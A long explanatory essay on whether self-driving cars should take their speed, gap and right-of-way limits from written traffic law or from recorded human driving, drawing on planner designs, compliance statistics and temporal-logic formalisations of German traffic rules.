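# Should autonomous vehicles take their driving constraints from traffic law or from real drivers?

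## What a driving constraint is and where it can come from

An autonomous vehicle's software steers, brakes and accelerates, and nobody on board has to watch the road. Someone has to decide in advance how fast the vehicle may go, how closely it may follow the car in front, when it must stop and when it may go first. These limits are called driving constraints, and they can come from traffic law or from the habits of drivers. The two sources differ because ordinary drivers speed, tailgate and roll through stop signs. Engineers ran into this difference soon after they put self-driving cars on public roads.

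In a 2009 test, a Google car came to a four-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign and drivers take turns. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) states the rule that vehicles from each direction must come to a complete stop before entering. The Google car waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they never did. ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* takes this story from a New York Times report. Stevenson's *Breaking the Law Is Safer When Everyone Else Is Breaking It* draws on the same report and adds that the human drivers kept inching forward, looking for an advantage, while the car stayed put.

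Stevenson concludes that the car needed to break the law to get across. That seems wrong, at least under the rule as stated above, which requires each driver to stop but does not require a driver who has already stopped to wait until everyone else has complied. The car probably got stuck because its programmers had added to the law an assumption that other people would obey it.

Over six years, Google's cars moved from following the letter of the law to following a mixture of law and local custom. By 2011 they yielded by the rules of the road, but if other drivers did not yield in turn, they edged forward to show that they meant to go. Chris Urmson, the project's technical lead, said the car could not drive in the real world without this behaviour, according to Owano (2011) in *IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars*. On freeways the cars left a shorter gap than some driver-training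 manuals recommend, to discourage other drivers from darting into it, as Johnson (2014) reported in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*. If a car always yields, the Google engineer Nathaniel Fairfield told Johnson, "basically everybody will just stomp on you all day." Fortune (2015) described cars that crept at stop signs and would edge over a double yellow line to pass a parked vehicle, although earlier versions had never crossed one.

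### How a planner picks a path

The planner is the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Many planners generate candidate paths, discard those that break certain limits, and rank the rest by cost, a number that adds up everything undesirable about a path.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the steps clearly. It combines a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, with a neural network trained on driving data. PDM-Closed, introduced in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), picks a lane to follow and generates 15 candidate trajectories. These combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions, which are the lane's centreline, a metre to its left and a metre to its right. The planner simulates each candidate on the assumption that everyone else on the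 road will keep their current speed and direction. It then proposes the one that scores best on traffic rules, progress and comfort. The neural network proposes a candidate of its own.

A verifier then checks only whether each of the two candidates would cause a collision within the next two seconds. It rejects any that would, however smooth or quick. A cost function ranks the candidates that remain, using a weighted average in which the time left before a possible collision has a weight of 7, progress along the route 5 and comfort 2. If both candidates fail the check, the car brakes hard in a straight line.

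Le Large and colleagues ran the system in simulation on 1,118 scenarios from recorded traffic. The system caused 40 collisions with the verifier off and 16 with it on. Both candidates failed the check in only 197 of 166,806 time steps, so the emergency brake was rarely needed.

The verifier enforces a hard constraint, a limit that the vehicle may never break. The usual driving example is "do not enter the junction on a red light". Mathematically, a hard constraint is an inequality that every acceptable path must satisfy, such as *d ≥ d_min*, where *d* is the distance to the car ahead and *d_min* is the smallest permitted distance. A soft constraint is a limit that the vehicle may break, with a penalty added to the cost function when it does. An example is "keep to the middle of the lane", which a car can reasonably break for a moment to leave a cyclist more room.

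The scoring formula of NAVSIM, a benchmark on which researchers compare planners, has both kinds in one line. As *DriveWLA* (2026) sets it out, with the abbreviations spelled out here:

score = (no collision × on the road × right direction × no red light run) × (5 progress + 5 time to collision + 2 lane keeping + 2 smoothness + 2 consistency) / 16

Every term lies between 0 and 1. Running a red light puts a zero in the first bracket, which makes the whole score zero. A planner that strays from the route's centreline loses only the lane-keeping term, so an otherwise perfect drive scores 14/16, or 0.875. The division between hard and soft constraints is less sharp than it looks in the formula, because somebody has to choose the thresholds. Under the default settings in *CodeWAM* (2026), lane keeping fails only after a drift of more than half a metre has lasted two seconds. Driving against oncoming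 traffic leaves the score unchanged if it covers less than 2 metres, halves it from 2 up to 6 metres, and reduces it to zero beyond that.

A constraint can also come from the candidates a planner generates, without any later check to enforce it. PDM-Closed keeps to the speed limit because it generates no candidate with a target speed above 100% of the limit. But the verifier in *Mosaic* tests only for collisions, and the cost function has no term for the speed limit, so neither would penalise the neural network for proposing to speed.

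### Three sources of constraints

The codified source consists of statutes, road signs, court decisions and official codes. Lawyers and legislators write these in ordinary language, so engineers must translate them before a planner can use them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys the methods. A common one is temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or for a set time. Researchers have used it to encode German rules on safe distance and overtaking. Since rules can conflict, some engineers rank them in a rulebook. For example, avoiding a collision outranks staying in lane, so the car may cross a line to miss an obstacle. This approach is appealing because the planner's actions can be explained in terms a court would recognise.

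Constraints based on real drivers come from recorded driving. One way to use these recordings is inverse constraint learning, in which an algorithm infers the limits drivers were respecting from the paths they took when quicker ones were available. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a test environment that uses highD, a collection of vehicle movements on German highways. The constraints studied there are a maximum speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and a minimum gap of 20 metres. A car at both limits would be half a second behind the next one. A fixed distance that is generous in a traffic jam is very short at that speed, so the form of a learned limit matters as well as the number. The other way is imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what drivers did without ever stating the limits.

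Hybrid sources combine the two, so written rules may set the outer bounds while driving data supply the priorities, parameters or exceptions. Google's later behaviour at the four-way stop was a small hybrid that took the right-of-way rule from the law and the nudge forward from custom. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, now does something similar on a large scale. A learned system proposes each path, and a separate onboard layer checks it against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

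NAVSIM contains a more debatable hybrid. Its scoring software cancels a planner's penalty on a rule if the human driver in the recording scored zero on the same rule. A planner that runs a red light loses no points for it if the human ran it too. This removes false alarms, which any automatic scorer will produce, but *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) acknowledges that it may also hide real failures, "since human driving is not always a gold standard for safety."

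### Constraints that nobody wrote down

Some developers train a single system on the whole task, from camera images to steering. In this end-to-end training, the network sees a recorded situation and predicts what the driver did next, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Training strengthens the connections that produce correct predictions and weakens those that produce wrong ones throughout the network, including the part that reads the sensors. Tesla replaced its older, more explicit code with an end-to-end system. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, said that "codifying human values was really difficult."

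Elluswamy's examples, reported by Teslarati, are small judgements about whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Nobody at Tesla needs to write rules for these. If the drivers in the recordings enter the oncoming lane only when it is clear, the trained network will tend to do the same, so its driving has a limit that nobody wrote into the code. A network can learn bad habits the same way. If it learns from people who roll through stop signs, it will roll through them too, unless the developer filters the recordings or corrects the result. Engineers have to find learned limits by testing and change them by further training, because they can't look them up and edit them.

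One experiment suggests that a system may not pick up the conventions of the road without learning from either traffic law or real drivers. The drivers in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) learned in simulation by driving among copies of themselves, with no reward for yielding at stop lines. In 63 test scenarios, two cars met at a junction or roundabout where a painted stop line required the car from the side road to wait. The main-road car gave way instead in 59% of them, and hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one. The cars had learned to take turns, but apparently without using the stop lines.

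End-to-end training does not rule out written constraints. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer that the term describes a way of training and leaves the system's architecture open. Understanding AI reports that Waymo trains its own model this way, with the separate checking layer on top. Waymo objects to relying on such a model alone, because even the best models "still hallucinate", as its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Learning from data also does not always mean learning from people. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but by the time of its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its fleet's driverless mileage far exceeded the mileage in those recordings.

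### Recordings of traffic, and who is driving

Much of the evidence about how people drive is naturalistic driving data, meaning recordings of ordinary drivers in ordinary traffic made by drones, roadside sensors or instrumented cars. The highD collection is one example. Driving logs from instrumented cars are used similarly, and NAVSIM draws on about 120 hours of them, according to *SV-WAM* (2026). Such data record positions, speeds and gaps more precisely than any questionnaire could, but not why drivers acted as they did. A car that passes a stop sign at walking pace looks the same in the data whether its driver had checked the junction carefully or was reading a text message.

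Evidence about machines comes from vehicles that assist a human driver and vehicles that drive themselves. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 is driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The car steers and controls its speed, but a human must supervise throughout and stays responsible. At level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and a human must take over on request. At level 4, which includes Waymo's taxis, the car needs no human within the area and conditions its maker designed it for. Level 5 would remove those restrictions.

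The difference affects what can be concluded from an incident. A person supervising a driver-assistance system could have stopped it from breaking a traffic rule, and may also be the reason for its clean record. Waymo argues that human supervisors unconsciously smooth over situations that a driverless car must handle alone. Waymo competes with Tesla and so has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the point holds for any supervised test, including Google's early ones.

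### What the law says, what drivers do, what a machine ought to do

People who argue about self-driving cars often fail to distinguish what the law requires, what drivers do, and what a machine should do. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

The law requires a full stop at a stop sign, but many drivers slow down and roll through. Alain Kornhauser, who directs Princeton's transportation programme, doubts that a machine should copy either. He argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* that the sign exists to give people time to look both ways, which a car with cameras, lidar and radar all round does not need because it can detect within a twentieth of a second whether anything is coming. His argument is sound as far as looking goes, but stopping also shows other drivers whose turn it is, and the Google car of 2009 got stuck over whose turn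 it was. Rolling through is common, but that does not make it harmless. In February 2015, a driver in California rolled through a stop sign and hit the side of a Google test car that had already begun to brake, according to Google's monthly report (Google, 2015).

Speed limits show the same gap. Kornhauser remarks that everyone knows 64 miles per hour is all right where the posted limit is 55, and asks why the legal limit isn't 64. An engineer who programs a car to drive 64 there is answering a question that the legislature left to unspoken understanding.

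The positions differ on safety, legal responsibility and public acceptance. The safety question is whether a car that keeps to the rules among people who bend them prevents collisions or causes some. On legal responsibility, a company can defend a written rule by pointing to the statute, but it has no text to cite for a limit that a network learned in training. People have objected both to cars that obey the law and to cars that break it. When the parts maker Delphi sent a law-abiding prototype from San Francisco to New York, other drivers responded with what one of its directors called "indecent hand gestures". The public comments in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) include complaints about driverless cars that ran a stop sign or parked in a bus stop.

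The last point is who has the authority to set a driving constraint. Google made an engineering decision to shorten its cars' following distance below what some manuals advise. Whether the shorter gap was a good idea is a separate question from whether a company, a regulator or a legislature should make that choice for everyone else on the road.

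## How far real driving departs from written traffic law

Drivers break traffic law often, but the rate depends on the rule, the road and what counts as a breach. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich rewrote German motorway rules as logical formulas that a computer could check against recorded traffic. They applied the formulas to more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. Nearly two-thirds of the vehicles broke at least one rule, even though the drones followed each one for only several seconds.

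| Rule | How a vehicle failed | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | Came too close to a vehicle ahead in its lane | 62.92% |
| Speed | Exceeded the posted limit, the limit for its type of vehicle, or 180 km/h | 77.92% |
| No needless braking | Braked abruptly when nothing ahead required it | 94.93% |
| No passing on the right | Drove faster than a vehicle to its left, outside slow or queuing traffic | 99.17% |
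| Keeping traffic moving | Drove at least 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed, with no slow vehicle ahead | 99.79% |
| No stopping, no U-turns or reversing, leaving an emergency lane in a jam | Broke the rule in question | 100% each |
| All of these together | Broke any of them | 36.56% |

The 100% scores are weak evidence of compliance, because the situations those rules cover never arose in the recordings. On parts of the German motorway network with no posted limit, a car broke the speed rule only above 180 km/h. A lorry broke it above 80 km/h on any stretch, so the 22% of vehicles that failed were not all cars exceeding a posted limit.

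The failure rates for the separate rules add up to 65.27%, and 63.44% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2% can have broken two or more. If tailgating and speeding were unrelated, about 8% of vehicles would have done both. The overlap is probably smaller because drivers need an open road to speed, and on an open road they have nobody to tailgate. Removing a small group of bad drivers would not be enough to train a system on lawful driving only, because most vehicles broke at least one rule, even in recordings this short.

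### What counts as a safe distance

German law requires a driver to stay far enough back to avoid a collision even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. It gives no figure in metres for cars, so Maierhofer and colleagues used a formula:

d = v_f² / (2a_f) − v_l² / (2a_l) + v_f t

Here *d* is the smallest safe gap, *v* is speed, *a* is a vehicle's maximum deceleration and *t* is the follower's reaction time. The subscripts *f* and *l* mean follower and leader. If the leader brakes as hard as it can, it travels v_l²/(2a_l) before it stops. The follower travels v_f t at unchanged speed while reacting and another v_f²/(2a_f) while braking, so *d* is the follower's total distance minus the leader's.

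The researchers assumed that the follower reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², while the leader brakes at 10.5 m/s². With both cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the follower needs 45 metres to brake and the leader 42.9. The follower also covers 9 metres while reacting, which accounts for most of the safe gap of about 11 metres.

| Standard, with both cars at 108 km/h | Gap in metres | Gap in seconds |
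|---|---|---|
| Munich formula, reaction time 0.3 s | 11 | 0.4 |
| Munich formula, reaction time 1 s | 32 | 1.1 |
| German rule of thumb: half the speedometer reading, in metres | 54 | 1.8 |
| British Highway Code: at least two seconds | 60 | 2.0 |

The strictest standard in the table requires more than five times the gap of the most lenient. More than a third of the vehicles failed even with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer but few people could match. A longer reaction time would increase the required gap, so at most 62.92% of the vehicles could pass unless the braking values also changed.

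Those values also affect the safe gap. If the follower could brake at only 8 m/s² against the leader's 10, the safe gap with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would rise to about 20 metres. Another choice is to give a driver three seconds to restore the safe gap after another car cuts in and removes it, before the formula counts a breach. That seems fair to the driver behind, but three seconds is a large part of a recording that lasts only several seconds.

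According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), 75% of cars in the left lane of motorways in England and Wales left a gap of at least two seconds. The higher pass rate on this much stricter test does not show that Germans follow more closely than the British, because the two tests measure different things. The British counters record each car once, as it passes a fixed point, in what is normally the slowest lane. In the Munich check, a driver failed by being too close to any vehicle ahead for a single moment. The Munich formula also requires a larger gap when a driver is closing in on the vehicle ahead. A car at 35 metres per second behind one at 30 needs about 29 metres, so a driver who comes up quickly behind slower traffic before changing lanes can fail without staying close behind it.

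### Stop lines and right of way

Two years later, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) applied the same method to two German junctions from inD, another collection of drone recordings. About 90% of the vehicles complied with the stop sign rule.

The real compliance rate is lower, because the rule has the form "if a vehicle passes a stop line at a stop sign, it must have stopped first". A vehicle that never passes a stop sign satisfies this automatically, and most vehicles in the recordings never passed one. The 10% of vehicles that failed the rule must all have passed one, so more than a fifth of the vehicles that passed a stop sign broke the rule. If only one vehicle in five passed a stop sign, half of those broke it.

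The test was strict, however. A vehicle had to stand still for three seconds with its front less than a metre from the line, and the researchers chose both numbers. A driver who stopped for two seconds would have failed, and so would one who stopped a metre and a half short. Maierhofer and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. Some drivers rolled through at low speed, while others stopped on the line or just past it. The 90% figure counts both together, although they are very different things to teach a machine.

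Drivers were far more careful about right of way. Almost all gave way to vehicles with priority and, when turning left, to oncoming traffic. The same paper reports that 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, but those were simulated vehicles with random behaviour, so the figure is not evidence about people. The researchers left pedestrians and cyclists out of their rules, so the near-perfect scores for giving way apply only between vehicles.

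### Speed limits

Compliance with speed limits is the easiest to measure on a large scale, because road sensors can record speed without any interpretation. The British figures for 2024 cover 598 million vehicle observations at 78 automatic counters. The American figures come from a survey in the summer of 2015 that recorded more than 12 million speeds at 677 sites (De Leonardis, Huey and Green, *National Traffic Speeds Survey III*, 2018). The American percentages in the table come from a short summary by the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, also titled *National Traffic Speeds Survey III* (2018).

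| Road | Over the limit | Over by more than 10 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 30 mph roads (cars) | 43% | 4% |
| Britain, national-limit single carriageways (cars) | 9% | 1% |
| Britain, motorways (cars) | 44% | 7% |
| US, freeways | 70% | 20% |
| US, major arterials | 59% | 18% |
| US, minor arterials and collectors | 60% | 19% |

The full American report gives slightly lower totals of 68%, 56% and 58%. In both sets of figures, most American traffic was over the speed limit on every type of road.

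Cars on British single carriageways averaged 51 mph against a limit of 60 mph, so most drivers had no wish to exceed it, and the low figure for speeding there does not show that they respect the law more. Lorries show this even more clearly. In 2024, 36% of articulated lorries exceeded their 50 mph limit on single carriageways, but only 2% exceeded their 60 mph limit on motorways. British law requires heavy lorries to have a device that limits them to 56 mph. An algorithm that inferred limits from motorway recordings would find a limit that lorry drivers seem to obey almost perfectly, when in fact the device enforces it.

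At the other extreme, 76% of cars exceeded the limit at the counters on 20 mph roads. The share is probably lower on 20 mph roads in general. The Department for Transport warns that its counters are mostly on through routes, while many 20 mph roads are quiet residential streets with bends or speed bumps.

In both countries, far fewer drivers are more than 10 mph over the limit than are over it at all. American drivers describe the same threshold in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026), which combines group discussions with a survey of more than 16,000 drivers. Many participants in the discussions regarded about 10 mph over as acceptable and unlikely to bring a fine, although some accepted as much as 25 mph over on certain roads. Drivers generally thought that the posted limits were appropriate but did not think they had to comply strictly. In practice,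 then, drivers observe an approximate limit above the posted one, and it depends partly on the speed at which they expect police to start writing tickets.

### Local customs

Some departures from the law are local habits that outsiders do not know. In Pittsburgh, a driver waiting to turn left at a traffic light will often go as soon as it turns green, and the first oncoming driver will wait, although the ordinary rule gives the oncoming driver priority. The "Pittsburgh left" helps on narrow streets without a turning lane, where one car waiting for a gap would hold up everyone behind it. But an oncoming driver who does not know the custom may set off promptly on green and collide with the turning car.

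The Munich formulas would not necessarily forbid it. They require a driver turning left not to endanger oncoming traffic. The turning car breaks this rule if an oncoming car close behind it has to brake, or if the oncoming car reaches the shared part of the junction within a second. An oncoming driver who waits for the turning car to clear the junction does neither, so the manoeuvre would pass. The same turn would fail if the visitor were driving the oncoming car. A formula that required the turning car to enter last would reject both turns.

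How drivers treat solid lines also varies with the street. On a road full of delivery vans, drivers routinely cross a solid centre line to avoid waiting behind parked vehicles. On an open road, a driver who crosses a solid line is usually overtaking where the road authority has judged it unsafe. Neither Munich study tested a rule about solid lines, and any single crossing rate would combine these two kinds of driving.

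### Convenience, coordination, necessity and error

These examples fall roughly into four groups, according to why the driver broke the rule. Departures for convenience save the driver time or effort when obeying would have been easy. Departures for coordination are ones that other drivers expect, where being the only one to obey would confuse them or hold them up. Departures from necessity happen when a driver cannot obey without getting stuck or breaking a more important rule. Errors are departures that the driver did not intend.

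Drivers roll through empty junctions for convenience. Much speeding is also for convenience, although drivers often explain it as coordinating with other traffic. In the AAA survey, 49% agreed that it was safer for them to go with the flow of traffic than to obey the limit. The Department for Transport cites a survey by the RAC, a motoring organisation, in which 39% of British drivers who admitted to speeding on motorways said they matched the speed of other road users. For speeding on 20 mph roads, the most common reason, given by 52%, was that the limit was wrong for the road.

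In Britain, speeding is more common at night, when there are fewer other drivers to keep up with, which suggests that keeping up with others is not the main reason for it. On 30 mph roads, 42% of cars exceeded the limit by day and 56% between the evening and early morning. On single carriageways the share rose from 8% to 22%. Heavier traffic may prevent some daytime drivers from speeding, so this does not rule out coordination, but the night-time figures are hard to explain unless convenience is also a large part of the reason. On motorways the difference was small, 41% against 45%, so drivers' claim that they speed to keep up with others is more believable there.

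Other answers in the AAA survey support this. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Details ‘Growing Acceptance’ of Speeding* lists the top reasons for speeding as getting past slower drivers (31%), arriving sooner (25%) and not holding up traffic (21%). Only the last is clearly about coordinating with other drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety also found that drivers blame their speed on traffic conditions and on one another, which is a reason to discount what they say about the flow of traffic.

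The Pittsburgh left is a form of coordination when both drivers know the custom. Google taught its cars to nudge forward at four-way stops, which is also coordination, though it departs from the law only if the law required the cars to keep waiting.

Drivers sometimes depart from a rule out of necessity, as when they cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry or lose their safe gap because someone cuts in. The law already provides for some cases of this kind. In a traffic jam, German drivers must leave a lane free for emergency vehicles, and the Munich rules allow them onto the hard shoulder if the motorway is too narrow to make room otherwise. A driver who uses such an exception has not broken the law, and a count that ignored the exception would wrongly include a breach.

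Errors include misreading a sign, misjudging a gap and stopping half a metre past the line. Even rare errors can do a lot of harm. Almost every driver in the Munich junction study respected priority. But according to official figures cited by Maierhofer and colleagues, mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, slightly more than the 16.1% caused by following too closely. So the share of drivers who break a rule is a poor guide to how much the rule matters.

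An engineer may have good reason to copy departures from the law that help traffic coordinate, and will often have to allow those made out of necessity. Convenience is a weaker reason for copying a departure. Nobody would copy errors on purpose, but filtering them out of the training data requires knowing which breaches were errors, and recordings seldom show this.

### What each kind of recording misses

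Drones film every vehicle on a stretch of road at once, which makes them good for measuring the gaps between vehicles. But each vehicle leaves the frame within seconds, so a recording can show that a car was too close to the one in front, but not whether it had been following that closely for ten minutes or was about to pull out. Drones also film mostly by day and in reasonable weather.

Counters in the road measure speeds day and night for years, but each covers only one spot, so their data don't show whether a speeding driver slowed down for a school around the corner. The British counters are placed where drivers can choose their own speed, away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras, so the Department for Transport expects speeding across the whole network to be lower than its figures. The American survey classed a vehicle as free-flowing, meaning free to choose its speed,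 if it was more than five seconds behind the one ahead. Although 56% of vehicles were closer than that, average speeds for free-flowing traffic and for all traffic were within 1.5 mph of each other.

An instrumented car follows one driver through a whole journey, and a camera facing the driver can show whether that driver was paying attention. This makes it the best of the three for telling errors from choices. But equipping cars is expensive, so the drivers are few, and they know the car is recording them. Developers' test fleets have a further bias because their drivers are often employees told to drive well. Recordings from these fleets may show better driving than the public's, which is useful for training but misleading about how people ordinarily drive.

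Surveys can cover drivers' motives, but they measure the share of people who speed rather than the share of journeys that involve speeding. In the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Most Coloradans speed on highways, new CDOT report says* (2026), 73% of residents say they speed on main highways at least some of the time. A traffic counter could record a lower share of cars speeding on those highways without contradicting the survey, because someone who speeds once a week drives past the counter within the limit on the other days.

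### Driving habits change

The share of cars over the speed limit fell from 50% in 2018 to 44% in 2024 on British motorways, and from 51% to 43% on 30 mph roads. The change is probably real, because the Department for Transport used the same 78 counters throughout, estimating missing values for a few.

American figures rose much more abruptly, and the rise is much less believable. In *National Traffic Speeds Survey I*, nearly half of freeway traffic exceeded the limit in 2007. Two years later the share was about 71%, and the average speed of free-flowing freeway traffic had risen by almost 6 mph. Drivers are unlikely to have changed that much in two years, and the survey's methods changed in that time. The researchers measured freeway speeds with sensors on the road surface in 2007 and introduced roadside radar in 2009. De Leonardis and colleagues add that the first survey concentrated on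 crash sites and that later rounds moved away from this. They compare their own results only with the previous round.

Penalties are no better as a measure of habits. The number of British drivers who received points for speeding on roads other than motorways rose from 678,367 in 2022 to 939,519 in 2025, according to UKROEd's *Number of speeding drivers on the rise*. Yet the share of cars that the counters recorded speeding on 30 mph roads fell from 47% to 43% between 2022 and 2024. More cameras or stricter policing could increase penalties even while drivers slow down.

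A constraint taken from real driving therefore depends on when the driving was measured as well as where. If a developer had set a car's motorway speed in 2018 to match the median British driver, the car would have driven at the legal limit, since half of cars were exceeding it. By 2024 the median driver was below the limit, so the same setting would have made the car slightly faster than most of the traffic around it.

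## The case for codified rules

If recorded traffic is so often unlawful, one answer is to take a car's limits from the law and disregard what drivers do. Its supporters tend to treat this as the obvious starting point. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, report a consensus among carmakers and traffic authorities that "autonomous vehicles must follow the same traffic laws as human drivers." Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) write in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* that the cars must "abide by the same rules that humans follow."

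Anyone can read a traffic code, so a cyclist can find out what a car must do at a junction without seeing its maker's software. Legislatures and ministries write the code, courts interpret it, and voters can hold the politicians involved to account. A limit that a company infers from its own recordings doesn't go through this process. The law is also the same for every manufacturer, and engineers can quickly update the version of it encoded in a car. Manas and Paschke point out in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* that when a rule changes, engineers can edit the matching formula instead of retraining a network.

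Engineers can also check a car's behavior against a written rule at every stage. Wan and colleagues describe using the same formula in simulation before a car is on the road, in the planner while it drives, and at a test site to judge what it did. Rizaldi and Althoff argue in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that if engineers can prove that a vehicle always satisfies the traffic rules, "it cannot be held responsible in a collision." That is too strong as a general claim about law, since in the Netherlands the owner of a car that hits a cyclist is usually liable even if the car broke no rule. But proof of compliance would still settle one of the main questions after a crash.

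### From statute to constraint

Maierhofer and colleagues turn a law into a constraint in four steps. They extract the rule from the legal sources, make it concrete, define the predicates it needs, and write it as a formula. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a vehicle at a given moment, such as "is standing still".

The German rule on overtaking speed shows why the second step needs lawyers. The statute allows overtaking only at a speed "substantially higher" than the other vehicle's. No computer can check that, but German courts have set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for lorries. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used the same one. They also needed a predicate for overtaking, which the statute does not define. Earlier researchers had taken it to mean changing lane, passing and moving back, but Esterle and colleagues followed court rulings that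 passing is enough. The finished rule requires a car to be going at least 10 km/h faster than the other vehicle at all times while passing it.

Exceptions go into the "if" part of a rule's formula. German drivers must keep as far to the right as possible, except in dense traffic, on multi-lane roads in towns (other than motorways), and sometimes on roads with three or more lanes in their direction. The formula therefore requires the car to keep right only if none of these exceptions applies.

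### The stop-sign rule as a formula

Maierhofer and colleagues wrote the German stop-sign rule in metric temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that can express durations. With their predicates put into ordinary words, it reads:

G( (passing the stop line ∧ at a stop sign ∧ ¬ traffic light working) ⇒ O( G[0, 3 s] (stop line in front ∧ standing still) ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment from now on |
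| ∧ | And |
| ¬ | Not |
| ⇒ | If the left side is true, the right side must be true too |
| O | At least once up to now |
| G[0, 3 s] | At every moment for the three seconds that follow |

The predicates need measurements. "Stop line in front" means that the line is ahead of the car and less than a metre away. "Standing still" means a speed of at most 0.1 metres per second, which allows for sensor error. A car is "passing the stop line" if the line is in front of it at one time step and not at the next. Under the whole formula, a car that passes the line at a stop sign with no working traffic light must already have stood still just before the line for three seconds.

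Suppose a driver stops half a metre short of the line, waits four seconds and sets off. The left side of the formula becomes true when the car passes the line. The right side is also true, because the car had earlier stood still for three seconds with the line in front of it, so the car has complied.

A second driver slows to 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, and rolls through. The left side becomes true in the same way, but the car's speed never fell to 0.1 metres per second, so no earlier moment meets the requirement and the car has broken the rule.

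A third driver stops completely, but with the front bumper half a metre past the line. This car also breaks the rule. The left side of the formula becomes true when the bumper crosses the line, and O covers only the time up to that moment, so a later stop, however long, cannot repair the breach. Many police officers would probably treat the third driver more leniently than the second, although both break the rule under the formula.

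The formula can also give a wrong answer, because O covers everything since the start of the recording and does not specify which stop line the car stood at. If a car stopped properly at one junction and then ran the stop sign at the next, its first stop would satisfy the formula both times. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each scenario contains a single junction, and they note that a real car can update the scenario frequently. The rule is therefore correct only if other software clears the car's history between junctions.

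Mistakes of this kind are easy to make and hard to see, so some researchers check the translation itself. Wan and colleagues describe each Chinese traffic rule twice, once as a formula and once as a state machine, a diagram of the situations a vehicle can be in and the moves between them. Software tests whether the two always agree and whether the formula has certain properties taken from the diagram. If either test fails, the engineers correct the formula and test again. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) used a proof-checking program to verify each step from an abstract rule to measurable quantities, then generated the monitoring code from the result.

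These methods catch logical errors, but not a misreading of the statute that the same people repeated in both descriptions. Recorded traffic can help here. Esterle and colleagues found errors in their predicates by running them on a public dataset.

### Monitoring and robustness

A run-time monitor is a program that evaluates such formulas while the car drives. At each time step it uses positions, speeds and map data to work out which predicates are true. It can also check a path that the planner has proposed, so that the car rejects an unlawful path before following it. Manas and colleagues add that after a crash, a monitor's log can show which rule the car broke, by how much and why.

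A true-or-false check of a traffic rule doesn't warn that a car is close to breaking it. A car driving 1 km/h below the speed limit passes, as does one driving 40 km/h below it. Some researchers therefore compute a trajectory's robustness, a number that is positive or zero if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it does not. Its size measures how far the trajectory is from the boundary between the two. Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, define robustness for several German motorway rules. For a speed limit, it is the limit minus the car's speed, and for safe distance, it is the actual gap minus the required gap.

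The numbers combine by simple rules:

| In the formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| A at every moment | The smallest value of A over the period |
| A at least once | The largest value of A over the period |

A car travelling at 28 metres per second where the limit is 30, with a gap of 15 metres where it needs 11, has a robustness of 2 for the speed limit and 4 for the distance. Its robustness for both rules together is the lower of the two, 2. If the planned path would shrink the gap to 8 metres four seconds from now, the value for the whole plan is −3, and the planner can detect the violation four seconds ahead. Robustness also distinguishes cases that the stop-sign formula treats the same. Since "standing still" means at most 0.1 metres per second, a car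 creeping at 0.3 scores −0.2 on that predicate and one driving through at 5 scores −4.9.

The weakness is that "the smaller of the two values" compares metres with metres per second. Engineers have to put them on a common scale, and no statute specifies that scale either. Gressenbuch and Althoff normalise distances over a range of 200 metres and speeds over a range of about 69 metres per second. On those scales, speeding by 3 metres per second counts almost three times as much as being 3 metres too close.

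Gressenbuch and Althoff use robustness to predict when other drivers are about to break a rule. They trained neural networks on the highD motorway recordings, with robustness values among the inputs. Predicting violations directly often worked better than first predicting each vehicle's path and then checking it against the rules. Codified rules can therefore help a car even where other drivers ignore the law, because they specify what to watch for.

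### Language models that read traffic law

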